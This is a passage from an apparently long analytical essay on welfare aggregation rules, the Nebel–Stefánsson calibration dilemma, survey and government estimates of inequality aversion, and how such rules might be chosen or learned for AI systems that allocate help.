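| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 304 |
| 10,000 | 1.23 × 10²²⁹ | 1.33 × 10²² |

The last row comes from Nebel and Stefánsson, who prove the general theorem. They find this dilemma even more forceful than the prioritarian one, because the verdicts are absurd even when someone gives up only a hundredth of a unit. The judgement about each pair also needs to hold for only one value of w and one arrangement of everyone else's welfare, because the weights depend only on rank and a single refusal permanently fixes the ratio between two of them.

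Under a Gini rule, a large enough gain always justifies the loss, which is not true under a steeply curved f. But the rule is linear as long as the ranks stay the same, so a smaller loss reduces the required gain only in proportion. If a unit is a year of happy life, taking one day from each of 5,000 people would still require giving the other 5,000 more than 10²²⁶ years each.

The number of recipients represented in the code matters to a designer. A food programme that treats a city as 20 neighbourhoods could use these weights and get sensible answers about large deliveries. If it later switched to individual households and kept the nine-tenths ratio between neighbouring ranks, almost all the weight would go to the few dozen worst-off households.

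### Limiting the judgement, or weakening it

An egalitarian could reply that small inequalities between the very best off don't matter. Nebel and Stefánsson therefore suppose that the judgement holds only among the worst-off tenth of the 10,000, with no extra priority above that. The rule must still forbid taking 2 units from each of 1,000 people to give the other 9,000 up to 1.14 × 10⁴³ units each. For someone who refuses only losses of 0.99 or more, that gain falls to 509 units each. The problem gets worse in larger populations. Among a billion people, applying the judgement to only the bottom 10,000 means that 2 units for each of them outweigh 6.76 × 10⁴⁴⁹ units for each of the rest.

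A narrower limit works better. If the judgement holds only among the worst-off 100 of 10,000 people, the theorem's reasoning gives a figure of about 68, which some egalitarians might accept. But then the limit has to be a fixed number of people, not a share of the population, and it is hard to think of a moral reason why the hundredth-worst-off person should get priority over the next person up in both a village and a country.

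Another reply is that gains this large would create vast inequality, which is bad enough to outweigh them. This reply is awkward for supporters of the Gini family, because under their rule it is always an improvement to raise some people's welfare and leave everyone else's unchanged, however much inequality results. Giving 5,000 people an astronomical gain is therefore an improvement if the other 5,000 stay where they are. It is strange to add that the inequality created by the same gain makes things worse overall once the others lose 2 units each.

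Some Gini rules never reach these verdicts. The standard one gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 3, the next 5, and so on. The worse-off half then has three-quarters of the total weight, whatever the size of the population, so any gain above 6 to the better-off half justifies a loss of 2 to the worse-off half.

The standard weights achieve this by dropping most of the small judgements. The tenth and eleventh best-off people have weights of 19 and 21, a ratio of about 0.905. From there down, the rule accepts a loss of 0.9 to one person for a gain of 1 to the person ranked just above them. In a population of 10,000, the two worst-off people have weights of 19,997 and 19,999. Suppose the worst-off person is at 10 and the next worst-off is at 90. The rule would take 0.99 from the person at 10 to give 1 to the person at 90, because the weights depend only on rank, not on the 80 units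 between them. An Atkinson rule with γ = 2 would give a small gain to the person at 10 about 81 times as much weight as the same gain to the person at 90.

Nebel and Stefánsson find it odd to care so much more about inequality between the best off and second-best off than between people further down. The ratio between the standard weights for the two best-off people is the same whether or not anyone is below them, so one can't defend the pattern by saying that a gain at the very top widens the gap between that person and everybody below.

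### Measuring inequality as a whole

Rank-weighted rules keep a limited kind of separability. If two distributions put everyone in the same order, people who have the same welfare in both don't affect which distribution is better. Economists call this comonotonic separability, and the second theorem relies on it to isolate each pair of neighbours. An egalitarian could reject this condition and treat inequality as a feature of the whole distribution.

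Nebel and Stefánsson test a simple rule of this type, from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which takes average welfare and subtracts x times the standard deviation. Suppose Ann and Bob have welfare w, Cat and Dan have w + 100, and we refuse to take 0.99 from Bob to give Ann 1. The trade would raise the average slightly and barely change the standard deviation, most of which comes from the gap between the two pairs. The rule rejects the trade only if x is above about 0.88. But if all four start equal, x must be below about 0.87 for the rule to let two of them lose 1 unit so that the others can gain a million. The rule therefore cannot reject the first trade and accept the second, whatever the value of x.

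The example shows that giving up separability is not enough by itself to avoid the calibration problem. It shows little more, because the rule is already indefensible at such a high x. When x is above 0.87, the rule ranks four people at w above two at w and two at w + 1,000,000, although nobody is worse off in the second case. Even at Rescher's own value of one half, the rule counts a gain to one person in a group of five or more equals as a change for the worse. Nebel and Stefánsson report a similar result for total welfare minus a multiple of the gaps between every pair of people, but the multiple they need produces the same defect in their population of 2,000.

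A milder rule does better. It takes average welfare and subtracts a tenth of the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between people's welfare and the mean. Under this rule, a gain to anyone is always an improvement. If 10,000 people start equal, it rejects a loss of 2 for half of them only when the others gain no more than 2.44 each. It also rejects taking 0.9 from one person to give 1 to another when both are at the average. But for two people well below the average, it simply adds gains and losses, so it would favour taking the 0.99 from Bob, even though most egalitarians would want it to reject such trades between people that far down.

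Nebel and Stefánsson think the calibration problem affects inequality-averse rules in general. A small trade between two people hardly changes inequality in a large, already unequal population, so a rule must give inequality enormous weight to reject the trade, and it will then also reject large gains that create inequality. They don't claim to have proved that every such rule fails.

### Sufficientarian rules

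Sufficientarians think what matters is whether people have enough. In the version Nebel and Stefánsson attribute to the philosopher Roger Crisp, people who are sufficiently well off have no priority over one another. Benefits to them can still count, and f is then concave up to a threshold and linear above it. The rule is still a separable sum of f, so the prioritarian theorem covers it.

Two of the harsher results no longer apply. Above the threshold, f rises without bound, so for any loss there is some gain large enough to justify it. The ratio-scale theorem doesn't apply because the threshold is a fixed level of welfare, and doubling everyone's welfare can move some people across it.

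How much of the calibration problem remains depends on how far below the threshold people are, because the straight line above it keeps the slope f has at the threshold. Nebel and Stefánsson calculate that, with a threshold of 100, someone who refuses a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1 at every level up to the threshold must prefer everyone being at 75 to half being at 25 and half at 26,859. If they refuse only losses of 0.95 or more, the upper half would be at 912, and for losses of 0.99 or more, it would be at 155.

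Many people would accept the last of these, and perhaps the second. But smaller stakes make the results harsher here too, so a sufficientarian has to say how small a trade the judgement covers and how wide a range below the threshold it applies to.

A different sufficientarian function, made of two straight lines that meet at the threshold, avoids the accumulation. The lower line is a little more than a ninth steeper. For two people exactly at the threshold, the function refuses a loss of 0.9 for a gain of 1, and a loss of 8 for gains up to about 8.9. A Gini rule treats two people this way at any level. But because the function has only one fixed kink, it is utilitarian between people who are both below the threshold, including those in the worst lives. It suits a programme with one important threshold, such as having enough to eat, if officials are willing to treat everybody below it alike.

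### Priority that depends on how well society is doing

The rules discussed so far fix the degree of inequality aversion in advance. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* instead lets it depend on social welfare. The motivation is medical triage, in which staff decide whom to treat when they cannot treat everyone. Hospitals often put the sickest patients first in normal times, but in an emergency they may prioritize those most likely to survive, as New York State's 2015 guidelines recommend for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic.

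A rule that maximizes the sum in emergencies, when social welfare is below some threshold, and the minimum otherwise can contradict itself. Suppose one ventilator would double the survival chance of either of two patients, whose chances without it are 0.1 and 0.5. Maximizing the sum means giving it to the stronger patient, for chances of 0.1 and 1 and an average of 0.55. Maximizing the minimum means giving it to the weaker patient, for chances of 0.2 and 0.5 and a minimum of 0.2. If the threshold is 0.4, treating the situation as an emergency leads to a result of 0.55, which is too high for an emergency, and treating it as normal leads to a result of 0.2, which is low enough to be one.

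The paper's solution is to give each possible level of social welfare, v, its own set of allowed weightings. A distribution's score under a set is its lowest weighted average across the weightings in that set. This score is the average if the set contains only equal weights, and the minimum if it contains every weighting. The distribution's social welfare is the v whose set gives it a score of exactly v. In the triage version, the set grows as v rises.

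For survival chances, the paper works out a simple case in which the score is a mixture of the mean and the minimum, and the share of the minimum is v itself:

v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum, so v = mean/(1 + mean − minimum).

The distribution (0.4, 0.8) has a mean of 0.6 and a minimum of 0.4. The formula gives v = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, and the mixture at that value is also 0.5, as required. Halving both chances gives (0.2, 0.4), for which the formula gives 0.3/1.1, or about 0.273. So (0.4, 0.8) is exactly as good as (0.5, 0.5), but (0.2, 0.4) is better than (0.25, 0.25). The weaker patient counts three times as much as the stronger one in the first distribution and 1.75 times as much in the second.

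No Atkinson rule can do this, because ratio-scale invariance requires the halved pairs to be equally good too. The paper replaces that condition with a weaker one, increasing inequality aversion, which says that an unequal distribution that is better than an equal one stays better when both shrink in proportion. The Kolm-Pollak form also satisfies this weaker condition, so a designer who wants triage-like behaviour could get it from an ordinary sum of f.

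In the paper's larger example, some patients have a survival chance of 0.1 and the others 0.5, and a ventilator again doubles either chance. With enough ventilators for half the patients, the rule treats the weaker group first if it makes up less than 18.75% of all patients, and the stronger group first otherwise. Part of this shift would occur even if the rule's priority to the worse off stayed fixed. When there are too few ventilators for all the weaker patients, treating some of them leaves the minimum at 0.1, so any fixed mixture of mean and minimum would also favour the stronger patients.

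### Priority that rises as welfare falls

The same paper describes the reverse case, in which the worst off deserve more concern in hard times. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students and grants to schools in its poorest districts. For example, someone might prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $25,000 and another $95,000, yet prefer incomes of $50,000 and $190,000 to $100,000 each. The second choice doubles every income in the first, so again no Atkinson rule on income fits both preferences.

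A similar rule for numbers between 0 and 1 gives the minimum a weight of 1 − v, where v is the score, which makes v equal to minimum/(1 − mean + minimum). This rule also scores (0.4, 0.8) the same as (0.5, 0.5), but (0.2, 0.4) now scores 0.222, below the 0.25 for (0.25, 0.25).

The paper's most striking version uses only the minimum until the worst-off person reaches a threshold, and only the average after that. It resembles sufficientarianism, but with leximin's strict priority for the worst-off below the threshold. If the threshold is 50, the rule ranks two people at 51 above one at 50 and another at a million.

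Triage and the Indonesian programme treat the worst off in opposite ways, and neither policy is obviously mistaken. In triage, helping the weakest can mean that many other people die. In a recession, a small grant may make the most difference to the poorest students, and a utilitarian could support the programme for that reason alone. Crisis policies are therefore weak evidence about how priority itself should vary with welfare.

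### Running the calibration tests on the triage rule

The calculations here are new and do not come from *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*. They use the formula mean/(1 + mean − minimum). Welfare runs from 0 to 1, so the small trade is now a loss of 0.009 for a gain of 0.01.

When two people are at the same level, the rule refuses the small trade if that level is above about 0.053. When both are at 0.5, it also refuses a trade in which one person loses 0.1, but only if the other gains less than 0.3. Like a Gini rule for two people, it has a kink wherever their levels are equal, so it passes the test that concave sums fail.

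The rule does much worse with 10,000 people. Suppose everyone has a 0.5 chance of survival, and a policy would lower one person's chance to 0.4 while raising everyone else's to 0.6. About 1,000 more people would survive. But the mean rises to 0.59998 and the minimum falls to 0.4, which gives a score just under 0.5, so the rule rejects the policy. This happens because the rule gives a share v of the total weight to the worst-off person, however many others there are.

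This rule escapes the theorem about neighbouring ranks only because it hardly ever implies the judgements that the theorem assumes. It is utilitarian among everyone except the worst-off person. For example, if the worst-off person is at 0.1 and two others are at 0.5, the rule favours taking 0.009 from one of the two to give the other 0.01, because this raises the mean and leaves the minimum unchanged.

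Other rules in the family could use a full set of Gini weights that become steeper as v rises. Suppose such a rule rejected the small trade at every pair of neighbouring ranks, in distributions with the same social welfare. Its weights at that value of v would then shrink by a tenth at each rank, and it would again give the verdicts in the 10,000-person table, both at that value and at every higher one. The rule could avoid this only if the small judgements held for different ranks at different levels of social welfare, and nobody has given a reason to want that.

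### The rules compared

In this table, small-stakes aversion means rejecting a trade in which one person loses 0.9 and another, who starts at the same level, gains 1 (or the same trade in smaller units).

| Rule | Small-stakes aversion kept? | Extreme large-stakes verdicts avoided? | Separability kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atkinson, γ = 2 | Only below a level of 18 | Mostly, though no gain to one other person offsets losing half one's welfare | Yes |
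| Kolm-Pollak, α just above 0.111 | Yes, at every level | No | Yes |
| Concave to a threshold, then straight | Only below the threshold | Only if the judgement covers a narrow range | Yes |
| Two straight lines meeting at a threshold | Only around the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Gini, each weight under nine-tenths of the next worse-off person's | Yes, at every rank | Only in small populations | Only between distributions that rank people in the same order |
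| Standard Gini (1, 3, 5, …) | Only among the ten best off | Yes | Only between distributions that rank people in the same order |
| Mean minus x standard deviations, x = 0.9 | Partly: it refuses to take 0.99 from Bob | No | No |
| Mean minus a tenth of the mean absolute deviation | Only around the average | Yes | No |
| Triage rule, mean/(1 + mean − minimum) | Only if the trade lowers the minimum, and not at very low welfare | Yes for two people, no when one loses and thousands gain | No |

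## What surveys, experiments and government practice say about how much priority to give

Nebel and Stefánsson rely on their own intuitions when they judge that one person should not lose 0.9 units so that another can gain 1. Economists have asked the public about similar tradeoffs for decades and estimated γ from the answers. Their estimates range from about 2 to almost 30, in large part because some researchers asked about income and others about years of healthy life. A γ for income can't be used for years of healthy life, or vice versa, and neither is a γ for welfare, which these surveys did not measure.

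### Four kinds of question

The oldest format is the leaky transfer. One person has ten times another's income. A tax takes $1,000 from the richer person, and administration uses up part of it before the rest reaches the poorer one. How much has to arrive for the transfer to be worthwhile? Under an Atkinson rule applied to income, a small sum counts 10^γ times as much for the poorer person. Someone whose minimum is $500 therefore has a γ of about 0.3, someone whose minimum is $100 has a γ of 1, and someone who would settle for $10 has a γ of 2. (This treats $1,000 as small compared with both incomes.)

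In the second format, people divide things between strangers. For example, would it be better for two strangers to get $50 each, or for one to get $40 and the other $70? Someone who finds these equally good has a γ of about 2.5, and someone who prefers the equal split has a higher one. The person answering gains nothing either way, so self-interest shouldn't affect the answer.

In the third format, people again have a personal stake, but they choose a society to live in from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will have, so they can't favor their own. For example, they might be asked what income for everybody would be just as good as a society where half the people earn $50,000 and the other half earn $100,000. An answer of $70,700 implies a γ of 1, $66,700 implies 2, and $63,200 implies 3. But a completely selfish person who dislikes risk would give the same answers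 as someone who cares about the poor.

The fourth format asks about public health programmes. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) gave Americans a version in which the poorest fifth of the population can expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72. Program A would add 3 years for the poorest fifth and 7 for the richest. Program B would add 8 for the poorest and 3 for the richest. Respondents say which program the government should choose, or that the two are equally good. They then answer six more questions, in which B's benefit to the poorest fifth drops by one year each time until it reaches 2.

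### Estimates for income

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked groups of students in Australia and Israel about leaky transfers. They found much less inequality aversion than economists usually assume when they measure inequality or work out optimal taxes. A function based on the Gini measure generally fitted the answers better than functions with constant inequality aversion, the class that includes Atkinson's. So even a precise estimate of γ may misdescribe how these students judge inequality.

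In *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, Seidl (2003) objected that the experiment did not let the students perceive inequality as either the Atkinson or the Gini measure defines it, and that its design forced them to behave as if they liked inequality. If he is right, the low estimates may reflect the design rather than the students' attitudes.

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, tried to separate risk aversion from inequality aversion, which are mixed together in choices behind a veil of ignorance. Participants chose between lotteries and between imagined societies. Their median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. For someone who chooses purely out of self-interest, with an equal chance of every position, that number is also a γ for income, but it describes how careful people are with their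 own prospects. Most participants were also willing to pay something to live in a more equal society, which risk aversion can't explain. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to risk and inequality.

The parameter γ can't represent this second motive, because an Atkinson rule attaches no value to equality itself. In the model that Carlsson and colleagues used, social welfare can even fall when someone with a very high income gets richer, which can't happen if social welfare is a sum of increasing functions.

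People also answer differently once they know their own position. Beckman, Formby and colleagues (2004), in *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position*, ran leaky-transfer experiments in which participants made some choices after learning their positions. In those choices, they responded very little to how much money leaked away and showed considerable dislike of gains to other people, whether richer or poorer. Estimates of γ depend on how much leakage people will tolerate, so choices that hardly vary with leakage can't be used to estimate it.

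### Weights that governments have used

Two governments have official guidance that includes a number for how much priority to give poorer people. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, allows officials to give more weight to money that goes to poorer households, using an exponent of 1.3. With that exponent, a pound for someone on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for someone on the median. The figure draws on research by the economist Richard Layard and colleagues into how people's reported happiness varies with their income.

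Circular A-4 tells US federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. In November 2023 the White House budget office issued a version that let agencies weight benefits by income, using an exponent of 1.4 that the office chose after reviewing economists' estimates. With that exponent, a dollar of benefit to someone with half the median income counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to someone with the median income. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003, which sets no such exponent.

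Both exponents describe how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer, so a utilitarian could adopt either. Neither government chose a degree of priority in Parfit's sense, though the exponents are easy to mistake for one because they have the same mathematical form as γ.

### Estimates for health

Shimamoto and colleagues surveyed 965 Americans aged 18 to 69 online in March 2023. They calculated γ from the point at which a respondent stopped preferring Program B. Suppose someone chooses B when it gives the poorest fifth 4 years, but chooses A when B gives them only 3. The researchers take the midpoint and treat the person as indifferent when B gives 3.5 years. At that point, B leaves the poorest and richest fifths at 61.5 and 75 years, and A leaves them at 61 and 79. An Atkinson rule ranks these outcomes equally when γ is 9.13. The middle three fifths don't affect the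 result because neither program affects them and the rule is separable.

The first three columns below come from the survey paper. The last column comes from putting the survey's starting levels of 58 and 72 into the formula for losses that no gain can offset.

| Years B must give the poorest fifth to match A | γ | Weight on the poorest fifth relative to the richest | Loss to the poorest fifth that no gain to the richest fifth offsets |
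|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 6.5 | 0.65 | 1.2 | none |
| 5.5 | 2.21 | 1.6 | 21.8 years |
| 4.5 | 4.45 | 2.6 | 6.2 years |
| 4 | 6.19 | 3.8 | 3.1 years |
| 3.5 | 9.13 | 7.2 | 1.1 years |
| 3 | infinite | infinite | any loss |

The median American answer was 3.5 years, which gives a γ of 9.1 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.7). *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) had earlier used the same basic questions with 244 people and found a median γ of 10.95. The median answer was the same in both surveys, and γ differs only because the English survey started from 62 and 74 healthy years instead of 58 and 72.

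The English estimate has a confidence interval of 10.95 to 10.95, because the median stayed in the same category when the researchers resampled their data. But that category is very wide, since someone who prefers B at 4 years and A at 3 could have any γ above about 7.4. At 3 years, A is better for the richest fifth and no worse for the poorest, so every Atkinson rule prefers A, and choosing it sets no upper limit on γ. If the survey had also asked about 3.5 years and the median respondent had chosen B, the midpoint would have been 3.25 and the estimate of γ would have been about 14.5.

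The value of γ can change a decision. Robson and colleagues apply their estimate to a choice between two ways of spending a fixed budget on reminders for bowel cancer screening. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Reminders for everyone would produce 4,000 such years per 100,000 people, and reminders aimed at the most deprived would produce 3,850. After an adjustment for inequality, the targeted reminders rank higher if γ is above 8. At their estimate of 10.95, the adjusted totals are 3,310 for targeted reminders and 3,260 for universal ones. At 7.5, which fits the median answers just as well, the universal reminders rank higher.

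The same answers fit a Kolm-Pollak rule with an α of 0.15. At England's current levels the two rules nearly agree: Atkinson gives the poorest fifth a weight of 6.95, and Kolm-Pollak gives it 6.2. If both groups could expect only half as many healthy years, the Atkinson weight would stay the same but the Kolm-Pollak weight would fall to about 2.5. The survey used only one pair of starting levels, so it can't show which of these weights the public would want.

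### What the larger numbers imply

The next table compares the estimates and applies the same formula to two people who start out equal. The highest value, reported by Robson and colleagues, comes from a 2011 study by Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya.

| Source | γ applies to | γ | Smallest loss that no gain to one other person offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book, 2022 | income | 1.3 | 90% |
| Circular A-4, 2023 | income | 1.4 | 82% |
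| Carlsson and colleagues | income | 2 to 3 | 50% to 29% |
| Shimamoto and colleagues | healthy years | 9.1 | 8.2% |
| Robson and colleagues | healthy years | 10.95 | 6.7% |
| Dolan and Tsuchiya | healthy years | 28.9 | 2.5% |

For two groups who can each expect 60 healthy years, 6.7% is about 4 years and 2.5% is about 18 months. England's poorest fifth can expect fewer healthy years than the richest fifth, which makes the result more extreme. At a γ of 10.95, if the poorest fifth lost one year of healthy life, no gain to the richest fifth could make up for it, even a thousand years each. The researchers did not ask respondents about trade-offs like this, and I doubt many respondents would accept this one.

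The table does not show that people care more about health inequality than about income inequality. One person can easily have ten times another's income, but the two groups in the health surveys differ by only about a fifth or a quarter. Across such a narrow gap, only a large γ gives the poorest fifth much extra weight. Across a wide gap, the same γ gives absurd results. In the leaky-transfer question, someone with a γ of 9.1 for income would approve of taking $1,000 from the richer person even if less than a ten-thousandth of a cent reached the poorer one. A food programme that used the English survey's γ of 10.95 would give a household nearly 2,000 times as much weight as one with twice as much food.

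### Answers that fit no concave rule

Health economists report the median because a respondent who cares only about the worst off has an infinite γ, which makes the mean useless. In the American survey, though, hardly anyone held the median view. Shimamoto and colleagues could classify the answers of only 440 of their 965 respondents. Most of the others switched back and forth between the programs, or moved towards B as it became less generous. Among the 440, 33% preferred to help the richest fifth even when that did not increase total health. Another 41%, whom the researchers call strict egalitarians, still chose B when it gave the richest fifth less and the poorest fifth no more.

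No sum of an increasing function can reproduce the strict egalitarians' choices, because any such sum ranks an option lower if it is worse for some people and better for nobody. The pro-rich answers require a function that gets steeper as health improves, which means a negative γ. Only 91 people, 21% of the 440 and 9% of everyone surveyed, gave answers that imply a positive, finite γ. The median answer falls between the two large groups, and only 35 people gave it.

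Some of this polarisation may be an artefact. Of the 440 respondents, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, which Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge are the easiest ways to get through seven difficult questions. They also cite another recent American survey that screened its respondents intensively and found no such polarisation. The English answers look more prioritarian, with 51% in the category that implies a positive, finite γ, 27% strict egalitarian and 16% pro-rich. But in two Spanish studies that Robson and colleagues describe, the median respondent chose B in every pair, so the researchers could not calculate a γ.

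The groups in these questions differ in wealth as well as health, which may explain some of the egalitarian answers. Shimamoto and colleagues note that people usually object more to health gaps between rich and poor than to health gaps between people whose income they don't know. A respondent may reasonably feel that the rich have enough advantages already, but a function of healthy years can't account for that view.

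The same difficulty arises with income. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments with real payments and found that a large fraction of participants reject the Pigou-Dalton principle. Participants also care a great deal about what caused the income differences. Someone who thinks the richer person earned the money may oppose transferring it to someone poorer without having any view about how f curves.

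### How stable the answers are

The measured value of γ seems to depend on how long people spend on the questionnaire, which a moral parameter shouldn't. In the American survey, the median γ was 9.1 among respondents who spent at least five minutes on the questions, not counting the three-minute explanatory video. It was 6.2 among those who spent at least ten minutes and 4.5 among the 104 who spent at least fifteen. Slower respondents may differ from faster ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that thinking longer lowers γ. Still, at the Americans' starting levels, lowering γ from 9.1 to 4.5 cuts the weight on the poorest fifth from 7.2 to 2.6.

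Robson and colleagues suggest similar reasons why their estimate is so far below Dolan and Tsuchiya's 28.9. They showed respondents a video meant to encourage slow thinking, which the earlier study did not. The earlier study also interviewed people face to face, where they may want to sound egalitarian. Its questions went down in half-year steps, which allowed more extreme answers.

Wording also affects people's answers about income. *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007) used a representative survey with questions about the real economy instead of classroom exercises, and its estimates of inequality aversion varied greatly with the framing. Under every framing, people's answers predicted their opinions on taxes and the welfare state, so the answers evidently reflect a real attitude. They may reliably rank people from less to more egalitarian without establishing the value of γ.

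An Atkinson rule depends on proportions, so starting levels ought to matter. Shimamoto and colleagues warn that respondents may be relatively insensitive to baseline health and to the size of the resulting inequalities. If people switch at 3.5 years whatever the starting levels are, the researchers' choice of starting levels determines γ, as it did in the comparison between England and the United States. The American starting levels were rough guesses, because nobody had published healthy life expectancy by income group when the team designed the survey.

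The size of the benefits can reverse people's preferences. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, a 2025 experiment, used person trade-offs, in which respondents weigh benefits of one size for some number of people against benefits of another size for a different number. It covered six sizes of benefit, including 20 and 50 extra years of life. When the benefits were very large, people preferred to concentrate them on a few recipients. A concave rule implies the opposite for people who start at the same level. Respondents may have thought that a short extension makes no real difference to a life while a long one transforms it. If so, years are a poor measure of welfare, and the answers don't count against a concave function of welfare itself.

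### The test nobody has run

None of these studies asked the same people about both the small and the large stakes that the calibration theorems connect. The health surveys use programmes that add several years to the lives of a fifth of the population. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgments of health inequality aversion?*, point out that studies in this field typically describe unrealistically large reductions in health inequality. The person trade-off experiment included no benefit shorter than a year.

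The fitted rules do have implications for small tradeoffs. With a γ of 9.1 and two people who can each expect 60 healthy years, a gain of 1 year to one person balances a loss of 0.87 years to the other. The rule therefore rules out imposing a loss of 0.9 years for that gain, as Nebel and Stefánsson would. But this result uses the Atkinson formula to extrapolate from answers about several years to a tradeoff of about one year, and respondents might reject it if asked.

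Researchers could easily test this directly. They could ask each respondent whether one person should lose 0.9 healthy years so that another who starts at the same level can gain 1, and repeat the question at several levels between 40 and 60 years. They could then ask whether it is better for two people to have 50 years each, or for one to have 40 and the other 90. Refusing every small trade but choosing 40 and 90 would be inconsistent with any concave sum.

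Nebel and Stefánsson's dilemma depends on people wanting to make both judgements, so it would be much weaker if few people did. If many did, additive rules would describe public opinion poorly, and a designer who fitted γ to small choices would build a system that most respondents would reject.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to an AI assistant that distributes help. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, working in fields of different richness, and earned a bonus for each tree. The assistant would follow one of two principles. Under the first, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people who already had rich fields.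 Under the second, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose a principle before learning which field they would have, while those in the control group already knew.

In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst off. Their odds of doing so were between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of the control group. The ratio of 9.3 came from the first study, which had only 239 participants, and its confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. The two largest studies, with about 890 people each, gave ratios of 2.6 and 2.2.

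The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In the second study, the veil made participants more likely to stick with helping the worst off when doing so would now cost them money. Of those who had first chosen that principle from behind the veil, 66% stuck with it, compared with 30% in the control group. The veil did not have the same effect on those who had first chosen to maximise the harvest. When that principle would now cost them money, 29% of those who had chosen it from behind the veil stuck with it, compared with 33% in the control group.

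Weidinger and colleagues think that concern for fairness explains the results better than fear of ending up with a poor field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. I would be cautious about that comparison, because people who have just chosen to help the disadvantaged have an obvious reason to mention fairness afterwards, while a general questionnaire on risk has no such link to the choice. The fourth study is also hard to explain by concern for fairness. Its participants were told, truthfully, that the other players were bots, so no other person would benefit, yet the veil still raised the odds of helping the worst off by a factor of 4.5.

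The wording of the principles may also have mattered. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of the two outcomes labeled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect on their choices. That study had 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the first study was about the same size and found a very large one. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people may need a description in words before they reason morally about a principle. The word "disadvantaged" may also have influenced participants' choices.

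The experiment can't be used to estimate γ, because a single choice between two principles doesn't show whether someone favours moderate or absolute priority. Weidinger and colleagues recommend offering more options in future, including hybrids that guarantee the worst off a minimum and then maximise the total. The stakes were also small, with a harvest bonus of at most £1.50. Participants chose a principle for sharing trees in a game, and we don't know whether they would want a hospital or a welfare office to follow it.

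### Whether the public should settle γ

Even if someone fixed all these problems and ran a careful survey with a stable median, a designer would still need a reason to adopt the result. One possible reason is that the public's judgements are evidence about which rule is right. Parfit told prioritarians to use their judgement, and it isn't obvious that philosophers judge a tradeoff between years of life better than anyone else. Another reason is that people should have a say in rules that will govern them, whether or not they are good at moral philosophy. Weidinger and colleagues appeal to something like this when they say that AI developers should not simply build in their own values.

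The two reasons call for different surveys. If answers are evidence, careful answers should count for more, and it makes sense to exclude people who clicked A seven times in two minutes. If the survey is more like a vote, it is hard to justify dropping more than half of the respondents because their answers didn't fit the researchers' categories. The strict egalitarians raise the same problem. They make up 41% of the analysed American sample and help raise the median to 9.1, but the resulting rule would reject the choices that put them in that group.

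Philosophers have also disputed the use of surveys as evidence. In *Empirical and Armchair Ethics*, Bognar (2012) responded to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, whose case against prioritarianism started from surveys about priorities in health care. He questioned whether the findings supported their argument, and then whether ethical theory should use such findings more generally. Even if a survey shows that most people treat choices for one person differently from choices between people, it doesn't establish that they are right to, and those who disagree can reply that most people haven't thought about it for long.

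The public might not choose a concave rule if asked, since Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that a majority will not necessarily support prioritarian policies. They also find that people prefer different distributions behind a veil of ignorance than they do as impartial planners, so someone has to decide which role counts before using the public's preferences to choose a rule. Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments like theirs can inform a debate about values but can't conclusively settle it.

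The most serious practical risk is that a designer infers γ from answers that were about something else. According to *Public health economics and upstream income-based policies*, recent reviews of public support for policies such as a basic income generally focus on features like whether payments are universal and what conditions they carry. People who oppose an unconditional payment may be thinking about who deserves it. If a designer took their opposition as a sign of low γ and used that value to allocate hospital treatment, the AI system would give little priority to people born with an illness they did nothing to deserve.

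I think surveys are more useful for rejecting values of γ than for choosing one. If most of the English respondents rejected what a γ of 10.95 implies about losing a single year of healthy life, a designer would have good reason to use a lower γ or a different kind of rule. The designer would learn more from that than from a more precise estimate of the median.

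## Learning an aggregation rule from human judgements

Surveys put the same few questions to many people. A designer could instead collect many judgements from one person, such as a dispatcher or a health official, and use software to look for the rule behind them. Each judgement records which of two welfare distributions the person prefers, such as (5, 5) over (16, 1). The software returns an exponent p, which equals 1 − γ, and sometimes a separate weight for each person affected.

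### How many judgements it takes

Pardeshi and colleagues want to recover the rule behind decisions like those US health officials made about schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. They study two versions of the task. In the cardinal version, the judge gives each distribution a score in units of welfare. If a judge scores (16, 1) the same as (4, 4), the power mean's exponent p must be 0, because the power mean of an unequal distribution always rises with p and here equals 4 only when p is 0. Real scores contain errors, so learning p takes more than one score, but the number required doesn't grow with the population if the weights are already known.

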